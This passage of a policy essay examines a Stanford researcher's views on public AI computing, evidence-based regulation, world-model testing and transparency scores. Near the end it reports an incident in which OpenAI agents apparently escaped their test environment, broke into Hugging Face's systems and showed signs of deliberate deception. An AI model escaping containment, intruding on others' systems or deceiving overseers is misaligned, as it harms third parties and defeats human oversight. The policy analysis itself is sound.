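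Those prices are from 2021 and the comparison may leave out some running costs, but other studies in the blueprint had similar results. Purdue University's own cluster, for example, was 2.7 to 5.5 times cheaper than the three main commercial clouds. Public ownership would therefore save money and reduce dependence, but a new machine would take about two years. Some dependence would remain because, as Ho and colleagues point out, the government would still have to buy its chips from a concentrated industry and probably hire a large technology company to build the system.

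So far the NAIRR has leaned towards partnership with companies. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners in the pilot, and Kantrowitz names Nvidia and Microsoft among the contributors. Google's support for the bill doesn't prove the critics right, since Google also hires the graduates and uses published research. But companies can stop donating computing. Wald's case would be stronger if he and his co-authors said how much of the NAIRR the public should own. The 2021 blueprint discussed this at length, while the 2024 brief asks mainly for better access to industry's machines.

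Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a research cloud would not shift the concentration of power within the technology industry and is no substitute for antitrust law. AI Now agrees, but disagrees with them about whether public computing is worth having before the government deals with the companies' power.

### Do universities need to build large models?

Academics have often produced important methods with little money. The December 2025 response lists two recent examples. FlashAttention, from Stanford and the University at Buffalo, speeds up language models by reducing how often the chip moves data in and out of its memory. DSPy, which the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts helped develop, is a toolkit for building programs out of language models. Neither required training a model the size of GPT-4. The success of the small protein model in the 2026 AI Index suggests that science also has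 many problems where a good idea matters more than a large computing cluster.

Ho and colleagues reply with an OpenAI analysis of 15 well-known AI advances between 2012 and 2018. Universities made four of the seven advances before 2015, and companies made all eight from 2015 onwards. But OpenAI chose the list to show the importance of computing power, so the list was bound to favour organisations that had a lot of it. It shows that universities had dropped out of research that needs a lot of computing power, but not that they had stopped inventing things.

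Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, argues that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can check whether a model works away from where its developers built it. Although this might suggest that universities should study models and leave companies to build them, Klosowski wants the government to fund projects that let institutions pool their computers and learn from each other's data while keeping control of both. For example, a university might lend a hospital its idle machines under an agreement about who pays for the electricity and who gets to use the finished model.

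Studying models takes compute too, though usually much less than training them. The bigger obstacle is access. A researcher who can use a commercial model only through the company's website can test its answers, but can't inspect the training data or rerun part of the training to find the cause of a fault. That work requires someone outside the leading companies to build good models and publish how they did it, as the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, did with Olmo 3. Public funding on the scale Wald describes could pay for more models like Olmo, which would be useful to researchers even if they never led the field.

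## What does Wald mean by regulating AI on evidence?

Wald wants governments to get AI companies to disclose more about their models and let outsiders test them, and then to use that information to decide which rules are worth having. He states this view most fully in two papers he wrote with colleagues. His own remarks are shorter, and the most detailed are about world models, the systems that predict how a physical environment will change.

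### Advice to the White House

In March 2025, Stanford HAI (2025) sent the White House advice on a planned AI Action Plan. Wald was one of the seven authors. They say a central obstacle to governing AI systems is the lack of reliable information about what the systems can do and what harm they might cause. They think their remedies would cost little.

Wald and his co-authors want the government to encourage or require developers to disclose how they build their models and what risks the models carry. They also want a system for reporting harmful behaviour, from a wrong medical diagnosis to help with making a dangerous pathogen, and point out that the Food and Drug Administration and the federal cybersecurity agency already run comparable ones. Outside researchers who probe a model for faults may break the company's terms of use and lose their accounts, or even risk prosecution for hacking.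 To protect those who act in good faith, Wald and his co-authors would make companies offer "safe harbors" and have the Justice Department promise not to bring criminal charges.

They oppose broad restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and "rigid liability frameworks" for their developers. They favour targeted safeguards against misuse instead. Their argument for this relies more on prediction than the phrase "evidence-based" suggests. They warn that broad restrictions would isolate American developers and make other countries more dependent on Chinese models, but cite no study of either effect. They may well be right, but anyone who proposed a restriction based on a similar forecast could be accused of acting without evidence.

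The authors worry that inconsistent state laws create uncertainty, but they ask federal agencies to share expertise with the states and respect their autonomy. That respect for state autonomy is hard to reconcile with the congressional draft that would both establish the NAIRR and override many state AI laws.

Wald's views on particular laws are harder to establish. The National Security Institute lists a Bloomberg interview with him in August 2024 about California's AI safety bill, and Stanford HAI lists remarks to Forbes in October 2025 on the state of AI regulation, but neither listing gives his position. Several of his HAI colleagues, including Fei-Fei Li and Daniel Ho, helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Wald did not, so its recommendations can't be assumed to be his.

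### World models

Wald has been more specific about world models. In an interview that Stanford HAI published in August 2026, he said that governments should act before the technology is "deeply embedded in critical systems", because a mistake by a system that guides a robot or a vehicle can injure people. He thinks regulation should vary between world models, with more rigorous evaluation for systems that are closer to physical action or a decision about safety.

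Before the interview, Wald and eight colleagues had written a brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), which explains why world models are hard to test. Suppose a developer trains a self-driving car in a simulated city and then tests its safety in the same simulation. If the simulated roads are less slippery in the rain than real ones, the car will learn to drive too fast in wet weather and still pass the test. The brief concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model that people's safety will depend on.

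Wald and his co-authors therefore call a rigid set of rules "premature and ill-conceived", but they do propose several measures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for the US government, would develop shared tests. Someone other than the developer would choose the test conditions and run the tests. Robots and vehicles would keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, inferred and did, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. Until better tests exist, regulators would keep requiring field trials under existing safety rules. Agencies would also use their buying power, for example by supporting independent testing of the systems they buy.

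The brief discloses an obvious conflict of interest. Li is on partial leave from Stanford to run World Labs, a start-up that builds world models, and HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, which also work on them. The brief calls for public funding for shared data from robots because start-ups and universities struggle to collect their own. As a start-up, World Labs could benefit from this, but it would also have to face the independent tests the brief recommends.

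### What can regulators see?

The computing gap makes it harder to regulate AI on evidence. Hardly anyone outside the leading companies can build a model as strong as theirs, so a regulator who wants to know how such a model behaves has to rely on the company or get its permission to examine it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agency buying a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to test the shuttle in rare and dangerous situations, usually in simulation, but the seller often owns the best simulator. Wald likewise warned in the August interview that governments could come to depend on private simulations they can't inspect or replace.

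More public computing would solve only part of this problem. NIST needs computing capacity to evaluate models, as Wald and his co-authors told the White House. But even a laboratory with thousands of GPUs can't examine a closed model if the owner refuses access, so rules on access probably matter more to regulators than computing capacity.

The 2026 AI Index has some evidence of how little companies disclose. According to a summary of the report, ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, developers released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025, or about 84%, without their training code, the program that runs the training process. Without the code, outsiders can't repeat the training or check it for mistakes. But a company can keep its code from competitors and still show it to a regulator in confidence, so the figure is a better measure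 of openness to researchers than of what a government could find out.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers much more. It scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including where the training data came from, how much computing and energy the company used, how it tested for risks, and how people use the model. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A company can score high by disclosing a lot, even if its model is dangerous.

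The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Index presents the drop as a fall in transparency. That is broadly right, but the scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of that year's rise came from information that companies made public in those reports. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. The added companies can't explain the whole fall, though, because Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six.

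In their advice to the White House, Wald and his co-authors, two of whom also work on the transparency index, had cited the rise in its scores in 2024 as a sign that disclosure can be fairly cheap. IBM's score suggests that they were right about the cost. But the fall in 2025 suggests that many companies won't keep disclosing information just because it's cheap, which makes a stronger case for requiring disclosure than for encouraging it. Wald and his co-authors had also argued that open models foster transparency, but in 2025 three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Anyone can download their models and see how they behave, but this reveals little about how the companies made them.

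The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, followed in January 2026. Neither of the two papers Wald co-wrote endorses or opposes these laws by name.

Disclosure is also less useful if every company runs different tests. Wald discussed the need for uniform benchmarks on the EqualAI podcast in July 2024. The problem remained two years later, when Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Results also depend on how a model is tested. On a safety benchmark called AILuminate, several leading models earned good ratings in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. A company can therefore look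 safe by truthfully reporting only its rating in ordinary use.

### Public trust

Wald and his co-authors told the White House that sensible safeguards would build trust among users. *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (2026), an article in *The Washington Post*, is also about trust. Sha Sajadieh, the editor of the AI Index, wrote it with a co-author who is almost certainly Wald, because HAI links him and Sajadieh to a *Post* piece of the same date on the same subject. The two writers argue that public opinion decides whether democracies can govern AI wisely, and report that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate it responsibly, compared with a global average of 54%.

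The figure comes from an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in the spring of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the AI Index chapter that reports it, shows that the United States was narrowly last, behind Japan at 32% and Hungary at 33%. The wording of the question may also matter. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said they did and 47% said they didn't.

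Americans who distrust the government are not necessarily against regulation. In another survey in the same chapter, 41% thought federal rules would not go far enough, 27% thought they would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Party loyalty also affects trust. According to GeekWire, Pew finds that just over half of Republicans now trust Washington to regulate AI, compared with barely a third of Democrats. Better evidence might produce better rules, but it is unlikely to do much to reassure people who distrust whoever is in power.

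### Who has to act when the evidence is missing?

A government that waits for evidence before regulating AI may wait a long time, because the companies it would regulate hold most of that evidence. These companies have little reason to look hard for dangers in their own products and less reason to publish what they find.

In September 2026 Wald moderated a discussion between three Stanford academics. He opened with the case of OpenAI agents that had got out of their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said that hundreds of agents had worked together over a long period, and that this showed how little researchers understand about what drives such behaviour. The political scientist Rob Reich was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception.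 The panellists' proposals included independent testing, greater transparency and public oversight, which are close to what Wald has co-signed.

The models in these incidents were not yet on the market. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that rules have to cover how companies develop and test models, because checks before release would come too late. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. The public record for 2025 contains 362 AI incidents of all kinds. The two numbers measure different things, but the companies clearly know a great deal that nobody else does. In March 2025, Wald and his co-authors asked for reports of harmful AI behaviour but did not specify whether this included models still in development.

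Rishi Bommasani, one of those co-authors, proposes in Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* that governments use policy to produce evidence faster, for example by supporting outside tests and protecting the testers. He also thinks the standard of evidence should allow for theory, as it does in economic policy, where governments act on forecasts. This would let governments respond to dangers that nobody has measured yet.

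The papers Wald co-wrote mostly support Bommasani's position. A government can adopt rules on disclosure, incident reports and safe harbours before it knows how dangerous a model is. But the two papers differ on what should happen in the meantime. In one, a company that wants to put a self-driving car on the road has to show that it works there, however well it does in simulation. In the other, the government in effect has to justify broad restrictions on open language models before imposing them.

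Zhang and colleagues argue that scrutiny should increase as a system gets closer to physical action or safety-critical use, which is a reason to treat the two differently. This works well for cars and robots but less well for language models, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without a robot or a vehicle. Neither paper specifies what a company should have to prove before running such an experiment.
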